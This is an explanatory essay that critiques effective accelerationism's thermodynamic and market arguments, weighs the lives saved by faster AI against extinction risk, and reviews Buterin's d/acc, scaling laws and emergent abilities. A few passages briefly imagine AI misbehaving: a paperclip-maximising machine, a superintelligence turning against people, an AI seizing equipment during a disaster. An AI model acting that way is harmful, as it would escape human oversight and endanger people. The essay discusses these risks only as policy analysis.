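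Physicists have argued for decades over whether driven systems settle into the state that produces the most entropy or the least. Ray and Boyd (2025), in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, studied systems that hop at random between a set of states while an outside pump keeps them from equilibrium. In general, the steady state produced neither the most entropy nor the least, but entropy production came close to the minimum as they enlarged networks in which most states connect to most others. Sparse networks became less efficient. This finding counts against any general law that nature favors whatever dissipates energy fastest, which is how Jezos and bayeslord explain why life replicates. It doesn't refute England, whose result concerns the heat released while a structure forms, not its rate of entropy production afterwards.

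### From molecules to markets and the universe

The second premise is partly right about evolution. Perunov and colleagues argue that for a system of self-replicators, their thermodynamic account becomes the same as the Darwinian one. They offer sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes as test cases for structures that do not arise by replication, and speculate that all of these have a common explanation. Extending that explanation to an economy would be a much larger step.

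Economies are made of atoms, so they obey the second law. England's method works even for loosely defined things, since it only requires someone to sort the microscopic arrangements into groups. England imagines a microbiologist who looks at every possible arrangement and counts the bacteria, and an economist could count companies in the same way. This would give the minimum entropy an economy must produce to grow. Judging by the result for bacteria, that minimum would be far too low to matter.

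Predicting which economy will develop would also require the other quantities in the 2014 formula, such as the chance that an industrial society turns back into a farming one in the same number of years. Nobody can calculate that chance. Economists also can't simply substitute prices and output for molecules. In *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems*, Marsland and England (2017) explain that the underlying relation assumes reversible microscopic motion and surroundings that start in thermal equilibrium. Simplified models that leave out the microscopic detail may not obey it, and even one standard model of chemical reactions stops obeying it away from equilibrium. Researchers therefore have to check each model, and Jezos and bayeslord offer no such check for capitalism.

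They also change quantities partway through the argument. At the start, the universe favours matter that turns free energy into entropy, but by the time they reach the "will of the universe", civilisations are turning free energy into "utility". Entropy has a definition in physics and utility does not, and in a market one often rises as the other falls. An LED lamp gives as much light as an old filament bulb for a fraction of the electricity, and people bought LEDs partly because they waste less. A defender could answer that total energy use has still risen as economies have grown. It has, but the usual explanation is that people found more things worth paying for, and that explanation does not depend on the Crooks relation. The separate case for markets, which uses a theorem about natural selection by the biologist Ronald Fisher, is an argument about competition.

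*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no error in England's derivation but concludes that the idea predicts very little about larger systems. Bare soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as a tree does, although the author conceded, after a reader disputed this, that it depends on the colour of the soil and the efficiency of the plant. The Earth as a whole takes in sunlight and radiates heat into space whether or not anything lives on it. Mercury, which is smaller but closer to the Sun, takes in a similar total and is lifeless. The difference between the two planets lies in their chemistry and temperature, which enter the formula through terms that nobody can calculate for a planet.

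The third premise concerns the whole universe, to which the theory does not apply. As the essay points out, England's argument needs an outside force that does work on the system, and nothing known does work on the universe from outside. Even if total entropy were the measure, life would contribute almost nothing to it, because black holes contain vastly more entropy than stars, planets and living things. In the essay's example, a civilisation that uses the entire output of the Milky Way stops two small black holes from merging in order to save an inhabited system. This would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could otherwise produce in billions of years, so maximising entropy would mean letting the black holes merge.

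### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the universe did tend towards civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help bring them about. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how one leads to the other. The step from the third premise to the fourth is a clear example.

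A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the point with a story. A doctor could treat your mother's cancer but declines, saying that she is middle-aged and that it is the "will of the universe" that she should die so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things. The doctor spends the rest of the visit explaining the science of nutrient cycles, which may all be correct but gives no reason to let her die.

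An accelerationist could say that the doctor is wrong about the universe's tendency, since a living patient works, consumes and helps civilisation to grow. But if she were too ill ever to work again, the same reasoning might support the doctor, and most people would still think that she should be treated, because they judge the tendency by what it does to people. The LessWrong essay adds that nature also had a strong tendency to kill infants, and nobody regrets resisting it.

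One reply from supporters of e/acc is that resistance is futile, because anyone who fights the universe will lose. According to Mother Jones, supporters see faster innovation as both morally good and inevitable. These beliefs are in tension, because if acceleration were as inevitable as falling under gravity, it would not need a movement to promote it. Verdon's own view is milder, that progress will continue somewhere while each society chooses its pace. On that view, a society can choose to go slowly without defying physics. It may fall behind its rivals, which could be a good reason to hurry, but that reason comes from competition, not from thermodynamics.

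The other reply is that the growth of intelligence is good in itself. Jezos and bayeslord call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" and want to preserve and spread it. This reply is better because it supplies the value judgement the argument was missing, but it also makes the thermodynamics unnecessary. If intelligence is worth spreading, it would be worth spreading even if the universe tended away from it, and perhaps more urgently.

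Valuing intelligence above everything does not clearly favour speed either, because it gives a strong reason to avoid an accident that might destroy the only intelligent life known to exist. How likely such an accident is, and whether going slowly has its own dangers, are questions about AI and politics. Energy use is also a poor guide to how much intelligence there is. One reader of the LessWrong essay compared measuring intelligence this way to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra mocked because it treats the use of a resource as an achievement.

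### Non-biological successors and conscious machines

The founders, Jezos and bayeslord, also use thermodynamics to justify their indifference to whether minds are biological. They argue that most free energy lies outside the solar system, so to keep growing, a civilisation must go there to get it, with minds housed in machines if necessary. They think working directly on moving intelligence to non-biological materials is among the best ways to help civilisation grow.

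The argument is reasonable as engineering, since machines already travel where people can't. But it depends on whether a mind can run on something other than a brain, and neither the Crooks relation nor England's bound bears on that. Even if machine minds are possible, that doesn't settle whether they should replace people or live alongside them. The founders answer that we would not exist if every species in our ancestry had feared its own offshoots. That is true, but our ancestors had no choice, and our being glad to exist does not show that they would have been wrong to object to being replaced.

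Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a sympathetic newsletter post, accepts that minds will eventually have to move to new materials and that people should align with the will of the universe. But the writer has doubts about the physics, and thinks that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

Consciousness matters to the argument because a future full of intelligent machines that felt nothing might be worth very little. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imagined being that behaves just like a conscious one but has no experiences. Jezos and bayeslord see no need to worry about creating zombie intelligences, because these would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones. They suggest that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain level of scale and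 complexity, just as water freezes below a certain temperature.

If "zombie" has its usual philosophical meaning, the claim fails. A zombie does everything that its conscious twin does, so it gathers the same resources and uses the same energy, and there is no evolutionary or thermodynamic difference between them. The founders may be making the weaker claim that any system without consciousness will be less capable. That could be true, but it is a guess about how minds work. The equations of Crooks and England include entropy, work and heat, but not experience. According to a Nautilus profile by Eck, England avoids the word "consciousness" because he considers it too loaded.

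The guess could also be wrong in a way that matters by e/acc's own standards. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that nothing guarantees that the best possible replicator or dissipator is anything like us. It might be a mindless machine that turns everything within reach into paper clips, a stock example in writing about AI risk. Such a machine could capture more free energy than any human civilisation, and so do very well by Verdon's preferred measure of progress. But it would defeat the founders' stated aim of carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars.

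## The argument from competition and the cost of delay

E/acc's argument for competition over central control does not depend on its claims about physics. It holds that when people are free to try more things, they make more useful discoveries that others can copy. In October 2023, Marc Andreessen added the moral claim that if AI can save lives, slowing it down kills people.

### The case against central control

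In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord give several reasons to expect planners to do badly. Planners rely on "low-order" models, which capture the direct effect of a rule and perhaps one round of reactions to it. A simple model of a rent cap predicts that tenants will pay less, and a slightly better one predicts that some landlords will stop letting flats, but neither predicts what builders, banks and voters will do over the next twenty years. Information also degrades as it passes up a hierarchy to the planners. Jezos and bayeslord think that even total surveillance would not help, since officials would still have to reduce what they saw to something a person can understand. Finally, if the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, everyone below them goes wrong too, while a bad decision by one firm leaves other firms free to carry on.

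The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against planning in the 1940s. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses a more recent and good example of the crude-model problem, from AI regulation. California's proposed SB-1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model of leading quality for about $6 million, and other developers began to use more of their compute for running models than for training them. Buterin had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source AI, but he concluded that it was too closely fitted to the technology of the day.

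This is a good argument against steering a whole economy, but most rules are narrower. To ban lead in petrol, a government needs to know that lead damages children's brains, not what the economy will look like in twenty years. In an earlier essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin lists environmental problems that people solved. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. Buterin credits these successes to deliberate, coordinated action rather than to an automatic "techno-capital machine", Andreessen's phrase for markets and innovation working together.

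### Fisher's theorem of natural selection

Jezos and bayeslord support their preference for variety with a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves. Fisher showed that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. In the simplest case, where offspring are copies of a single parent, the gain in one generation is

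change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

In a population with equal numbers of two types, one with fitness 1.0 and the other with fitness 1.2, the mean fitness is 1.1. Each type is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and the predicted gain in mean fitness is 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Counting offspring gives the same answer. A hundred of each type leave 100 and 120 offspring, so the fitter type's share rises from 50% to 54.5%, and the new mean is 1.109. If the two fitnesses were 0.9 and 1.3, the mean would still be 1.1 but the gain would be four times as large, and if everyone had fitness 1.1, there would be no gain.

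Variety speeds up selection, but selection also uses it up. After twenty generations, the fitter type in the first example makes up about 97% of the population, and the gain per generation has fallen to less than a tenth of what it was. The equivalent in a market is one company that has beaten all the others. New companies can restore variety, and so can a regulator who breaks up the winner. Regulation therefore does not always reduce variety, although e/acc supposes that it does.

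The theorem also assumes that offspring inherit the differences in fitness, which is only partly true of companies. Rivals can copy a production method or hire away the people who know it, but they cannot copy luck, a good location or a gifted founder. If only half the variance passes to the next generation, the gain is about half as large. Unlike genes, companies can also redesign themselves on purpose, so a market may improve faster than the theorem predicts.

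For AI, the most important assumption behind Fisher's result is that the environment is fixed. The result isolates the effect of selection while each type's fitness stays the same, but a company's prospects depend on what other companies do. Suppose that half the AI companies are careful and half are hasty, with the same growth factors as before, 1.0 and 1.2. This time, hasty companies cause accidents that frighten customers and hurt the whole industry, so that every rise of ten percentage points in their share lowers every company's growth factor by 0.04. After one round, the hasty companies' share has risen to 54.5%, as before, but both growth factors have fallen by 0.018, and the mean has dropped from 1.1 to 1.091. Because hasty companies grow faster than careful ones at every step, the industry ends up entirely hasty if this continues, with a growth factor of 1.0. An entirely careful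 industry would have had a growth factor of 1.2.

Fitness in a market is growth or profit, which may not match what is good for people. Cigarette makers, for example, grew and made large profits for most of the twentieth century while selling a harmful product. The theorem therefore supports competition where companies grow by being useful and pay for the damage they do, but it can't show that AI companies meet those conditions.

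### Lives saved sooner and the risk of catastrophe

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which runs to more than 5,000 words, mostly praises technology and markets. In it, he writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. His other examples of where AI could save lives, which TechRadar reprints, are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

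Delaying a useful technology can kill people, and anyone who wants to slow one should have to count those who will die waiting for it. Buterin points out that both world wars show up as dips in a chart of life expectancy over the last century, but that the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He also thinks American drug regulators approve treatments much too slowly, and cites the delays to Covid and malaria vaccines as examples.

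In response to the manifesto, Fortune argued that hardly anyone wants to slow medical AI and that AI could also end lives. A government could in principle restrict the most powerful general models without restricting programs that read scans or design drugs. Buterin suggests exempting biomedical AI from any ban, but warns that slowing one sector is risky because technologies depend on one another. A general model that is good at science might find drugs that a specialised one would miss, and delaying it would then cause deaths too.

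The other objection is that hurrying could cause more deaths than it prevents. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.3 billion. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year sooner would save 6 million people. But if hurrying also adds a small probability, p, of a catastrophe that kills everyone, the expected loss is p × 8.3 billion lives. That loss exceeds the 6 million saved if p is more than about 0.07%, or one chance in 1,400.

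| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives saved by arriving a year sooner | Added risk at which hurrying stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.007% |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07% |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.36% |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.72% |

Even if AI abolished death, getting it a year sooner would justify at most 0.72 percentage points of added extinction risk, because 0.72% of the world's people die each year. Counting future generations would make the acceptable risk much smaller, since extinction would prevent them from living.

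The decision therefore depends on how much risk a year of speed adds, not on the size of the medical benefit. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10% on average. If hurrying by a year raised a 5% risk to 5.5%, the expected loss would be about 41 million lives, more than AI would save by preventing half of all deaths for a year. If hurrying added no risk, Andreessen would be right however high the existing risk was. And if waiting allowed a more reckless developer to build the technology first, delay would increase both the risk from AI and the number of deaths that AI could have prevented. The researchers' figure is a guess about the total risk, and there is no good measurement of how the risk changes with speed.

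People who have studied the risk disagree about whether to pause AI development despite foreign competition. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote an essay in September 2026 asking AI companies to slow their rollout of more powerful tools, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). He still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes him in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks a single year of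 delay may achieve little by itself and would be valuable mainly for the chance of a deal.

The calculation also changes if a pause never ends. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), a LessWrong post by wolajacy, argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If superintelligence would let everyone now alive live ten times as long, and only those people count, building it would be worth a risk of up to 90%, because a one-in-ten chance of ten lifetimes has the same expected value as one lifetime for certain. Few people would accept that gamble on behalf of everyone else, and it looks far worse once future generations count.

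Wolajacy thinks that a pause might be permanent because it would scare off the investors whose money now makes AI advance quickly, leaving only the gradual fall in the cost of computing to drive progress. The loss of investment could plausibly turn a one-year pause into a ten-year one. But wolajacy also accepts that cheaper computing drives progress in the long run, so the result might be a long delay instead of a permanent one. A ten-year delay that leads to 6 million deaths a year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points.

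Andreessen's word "murder" depends on treating failing to save someone as equivalent to killing them. Most people and legal systems distinguish the two. If he is right to ignore the distinction, the same standard applies to anyone who raises the chance of disaster by speeding up AI, and the argument again requires comparing how many lives would be lost through delay and through acceleration.

### Outsiders, races and errors that cannot be undone

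Markets work well when buyers and sellers bear the consequences of what they do. Molly White objects in Citation Needed that the technology industry's habit of building first and fixing problems later has harmed people who had no say, citing online radicalisation and growing surveillance. A company that halves its safety testing keeps all the savings, but bears only a small part of the harm if its model helps someone make a virus. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) treats safety as a public good that markets undersupply, and compares the remedy to a carbon price. Such a price would not require a regulator to predict how the technology will develop, so it avoids much of e/acc's complaint about crude models.

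When being first is worth a great deal, a company might prefer to spend six more months on testing, but not if a rival will use that time to take its customers. Competition can therefore make every company move fast even when all of them would prefer to go slowly. E/acc's supporters think this pressure is good because it stops any one company from withholding a useful product.

Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. Buterin observes that the next version of a technology often fixes problems caused by the last, as happened with smog in cities. London could clean its air after the terrible smog of 1952, but Buterin thinks that if a superintelligent AI turned against people, there might be no survivors to learn from the mistake. An accelerationist can answer that people have predicted disaster from many technologies and have usually been wrong. That is a reason to doubt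 any particular prediction, but it does not make trial and error suitable for a failure that nobody recovers from.

Some people who want faster progress accept slower development because they think it helps progress. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

### Whether competition or regulation concentrates power

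Buterin fears that AI will remove the practical limits on tyranny. Rulers of large empires used to need thousands of officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order or look the other way. Robot armies would have no soldiers who could refuse to fire. In 2023, OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar tools could let an elite of 500 people, or a board of five, control a whole country.

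Effective accelerationists answer that many competing AIs would check one another. In their view, no company or government could dominate if its rivals had systems nearly as good, and the danger would come from a regulator who left only one or two developers in business. Andreessen goes further and claims that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels" (quoted in Naked Capitalism, 2025). This is true of many markets, but not of those where the largest company has a lasting advantage, such as water supply, where nobody would build a second network.

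Whether rival AIs would stay in balance depends on how they improve, a question Buterin discussed with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If one system is 10% ahead of another and both improve by the same percentage each year, the leader stays 10% ahead. But a system that helps to design its successor may improve faster the better it gets. If each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its ability, the gap widens quickly. Starting from abilities of 1.0 and 1.1, the follower reaches 10 when the leader reaches 110, which is 11 times as high. E/acc's reply is much more convincing if both systems improve by the same percentage each year.

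Buterin has some experience of trying to keep such a balance. Ethereum runs on several competing programs, and its community does not want any one to control more than half of the network. Prysm, the most popular, saw its share fall from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people campaigned for users to switch. Buterin doubts that anyone could do the same with AIs more capable than the people trying to restrain them.

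E/acc has a stronger argument when it warns about regulators. A licence that costs $10 million is a minor expense for Google but more than a small start-up can afford, so licensing can protect the largest companies from competition. Some safety proposals go much further and would give advanced AI to a single international body, which Buterin thinks could turn into a world government. In nine polls, he asked his social media followers whether they would prefer one group to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose to wait in every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, and the margin was at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small and his followers are unusual, but the results are awkward for both sides, because respondents preferred the delay that e/acc opposes to the central control that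 some safety proposals would create.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin proposed d/acc in *My techno-optimism*, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He shares e/acc's enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. He therefore thinks developers should put most of their effort into technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Effective altruists had already proposed a similar idea called "differential technology development".

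Buterin argues that people can govern themselves more freely where defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains helped it stay independent while it left most decisions to its cantons and voters. On the open steppe, where attack was easy, people needed a strong ruler to protect them. Buterin hopes technology can offer protection similar to that of the mountains. His examples include air filters and quickly made vaccines against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and tools such as Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users with opposing politics agree on them. If these worked well, a society would have less need for lockdowns, surveillance or censorship.

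In the calculation above, d/acc is meant to reduce the chance or the death toll of a catastrophe without making patients wait for new medicines, so it is attractive whatever the true risk is. Its weakness is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds security flaws is useful to the company that wants to fix them and to the criminal who wants to exploit them, and who benefits more depends on who gets it first. Buterin accepts that the categories are imperfect and that defensive tools alone do not solve the problem of superintelligence. He suggests addressing that problem with increasingly close links between people and machines, beginning with better tools and perhaps ending with minds that run on computers.

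He found the objection about time the most persuasive. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may not be time to build the defences. He therefore proposed two kinds of regulation in his January 2025 update and tried to design both to avoid the faults of SB-1047.

The milder one is legal liability, which lets people sue for damage without the government having to specify how to build a safe model. He would hold users liable as well as the companies that develop and supply the AI. More unusually, he would extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a disaster, to give them a reason to secure it in advance.

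If liability proved too weak, Buterin would prepare a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received three digital signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so a government could not exempt its own army. Consumer devices would be unaffected. Buterin regards the pause as a way to gain time, since he expects that anything a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop about five years later. The scheme is far from e/acc's preference for leaving things to the market, and it would let three institutions shut down the whole industry's chips, although they could not single out particular companies or countries.

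Buterin and Verdon debated on a podcast that a16z reposted in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* They discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration and how open-source software and locally run AI could help spread its benefits, according to the show notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reported that Buterin had also criticised a developer's autonomous AI agent that February for "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and machines. An agent that works unchecked for months has more time to go wrong.

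By November 2026, Buterin was mainly criticising a plan popular with people who worry about AI. The writer Scott Alexander had defended what he called "plan C", in which the more responsible companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin replies that this is functionally the same as the nationalist plan to win the race for America, because supporters of each plan assume their own side can be trusted with the lead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* summarises his argument that if several companies adopted plan C, each would see the others as the danger and speed up. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in any of this.

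His alternative combines distributed defences and international oversight with models whose weights anyone can download. Open weights would give a hospital in Kenya the same defensive tools as a company in California, and would make it harder for one laboratory to dominate. Attackers would also get the weights, and a developer who discovers that a published model is dangerous cannot take it back.

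## What scaling laws say and what the scaling hypothesis adds

Andreessen, in his hopes for medicine, and Buterin, in his fears about tyranny, both assume that AI will become much more capable. The best-measured reason to expect this comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, training data and compute. The scaling hypothesis starts from these formulas but goes well beyond them.

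### The power laws of 2020 and their revision

In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers of many sizes on varying amounts of text and measured the loss of each. When data and training time were plentiful, loss depended on the number of weights, N, in a simple way:

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

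This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Doubling the number of weights cuts the loss by about 5%, whether the model starts with a million weights or a billion. Similar formulas held for data and compute, and some of the trends continued over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, whether deep and narrow or shallow and wide, made little difference by comparison.

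A company could now train some small models, extend the line and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. The 2020 paper also advised putting most new compute into bigger models, so that a company with ten times the compute would use 5.5 times the weights but only 1.8 times the text.

That advice turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

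Their formula for the loss has three parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since even a perfect model could not predict every word a writer chooses. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The published error margins were also far too narrow. Justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

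### What a hundred times the compute buys

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and ten times its data needs a hundred times the compute. The original constants give these losses:

| Weights | Tokens | Operations | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
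| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next lowers it by 0.06. With the corrected constants, the first increase lowers the loss by 0.08, from 1.97 to 1.89.

A fall of 0.12 is hard to interpret because loss is an average of logarithms. The larger model typically gives the correct next token about 13% more probability. If the gain is spread evenly over all tokens, the model is slightly better at everything and few users would notice. But if the two models do equally well on 24 of every 25 tokens, most of them easy words such as "of", and the whole gain falls on the remaining one, the larger model gives that token about 22 times as much probability, perhaps 86% instead of 4%. If such tokens are the answers to sums, the larger model can do arithmetic and the smaller one can't. The loss is the same in both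 cases, so nobody can tell from the loss alone which has happened.

### The hypothesis, premise by premise

The scaling hypothesis needs three claims:

1. Loss keeps falling as developers add compute, data and weights.
2. Lower loss brings broader ability.
3. Enough breadth of ability amounts to general intelligence.

Scaling laws directly support only the claim that loss keeps falling, and only near the range researchers have tested. Genewein and colleagues call the laws highly predictive over a limited range but mention cases in which simple versions break down. A fitted curve also doesn't show that anyone can obtain a hundred times more chips or text. Sarma and colleagues count the laws as only one useful input to a forecast of AGI, alongside trends in computing and investment.

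Reasonable evidence links lower loss to broader ability, but it is correlational. Across public models from different developers, average benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line with how well the models predict text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has illustrated a plausible explanation with a detective novel whose last page reveals the murderer's name. To predict that name well, a model has to follow the plot and weigh the clues. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a recent version of the argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks most of the varied techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

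Pachocki also calls the predictor a "compressor", because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. A good code gives short labels to likely tokens and long ones to unlikely tokens. The ideal length for a token of probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one eighth takes three bits. In the example above, the text would shrink from 2.79 to 2.62 bits per token. A model can save those bits by understanding the text better, but also by memorising names or picking up habits of style, so better compression may not mean greater intelligence.

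Under the economic definition, breadth amounts to general intelligence if it covers whole jobs, but under the learning-based definition, a model might cover an enormous number of tasks and still fail. Boris Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* takes the learning-based view. It describes the strong scaling hypothesis as a bet that the structure of general intelligence is latent in large, varied datasets and that a large enough model will extract it. Kriuk agrees that scale has brought remarkable coverage of tasks, but objects that a transformer with 70 billion weights does not turn into a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) when a decision tree would solve the problem better. This is true of the network design, but the objection is less convincing against a whole system, since a language model can write a decision-tree program and run it, as a person could.

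Many supporters of scaling draw on "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published in 2019. Sutton found the same pattern across seventy years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers tried to build human knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first. Then computing became cheaper, and simpler methods that could use more of it overtook these programs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how strong players think. Sutton concluded that researchers should pursue search and learning, the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

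Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is a good argument against building human knowledge into AI systems by hand. But it compares methods, and the best available method could still fall short of general intelligence. Language models are also an awkward example of the lesson, because they use a general method to learn from text in which people have written down what they know. Sutton himself came to doubt that they fit his argument.

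### Emergent abilities

Loss falls smoothly with scale, but Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that ability often does not rise as smoothly, which makes it harder for developers to predict what the next model will be able to do. They collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models scored close to zero or no better than chance while models above a certain size did much better. They called an ability emergent if extrapolating from smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

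Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently, has about a 0.1% chance of a correct answer. At 80% per token the chance is 11%, at 90% it is 35% and at 99% it is 90%. Accuracy per token can improve steadily while the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

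This is a strong explanation of jumps on tests that allow no partial credit, and it means finer measurements can sometimes give advance warning of them. It matters less to someone using the model, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. It also doesn't cover every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks was no better than random guessing until loss fell below a certain level, even when they used smoother scores.

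Specific abilities are still hard to forecast from loss. A LessWrong discussion, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, includes an imagined conversation with a forecaster who can extend the loss curve as far as anyone likes, but doesn't know when models will solve a well-known reasoning test or which ability will appear next.

OpenAI's forecasts have the same gap. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures are lower than Chinchilla's because the test set is computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted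 in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (reported in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In 2020, researchers used "scaling" to mean scaling up pretraining. The word now also covers doing more reinforcement learning after pretraining and letting the finished model write a longer chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI combined these two methods in its o1 model in September 2024, and *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for each. On a difficult American mathematics examination, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved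 74%. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%.

None of this improvement appears in the pretraining loss, which developers measure before reinforcement learning begins. Writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower it either. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of figures from Anthropic, compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index:

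| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built mainly by scaling up pretraining, has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Lower loss may help, other things being equal, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o suggests, but it was not the main source of progress from 2023 to 2025. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely after pretraining.

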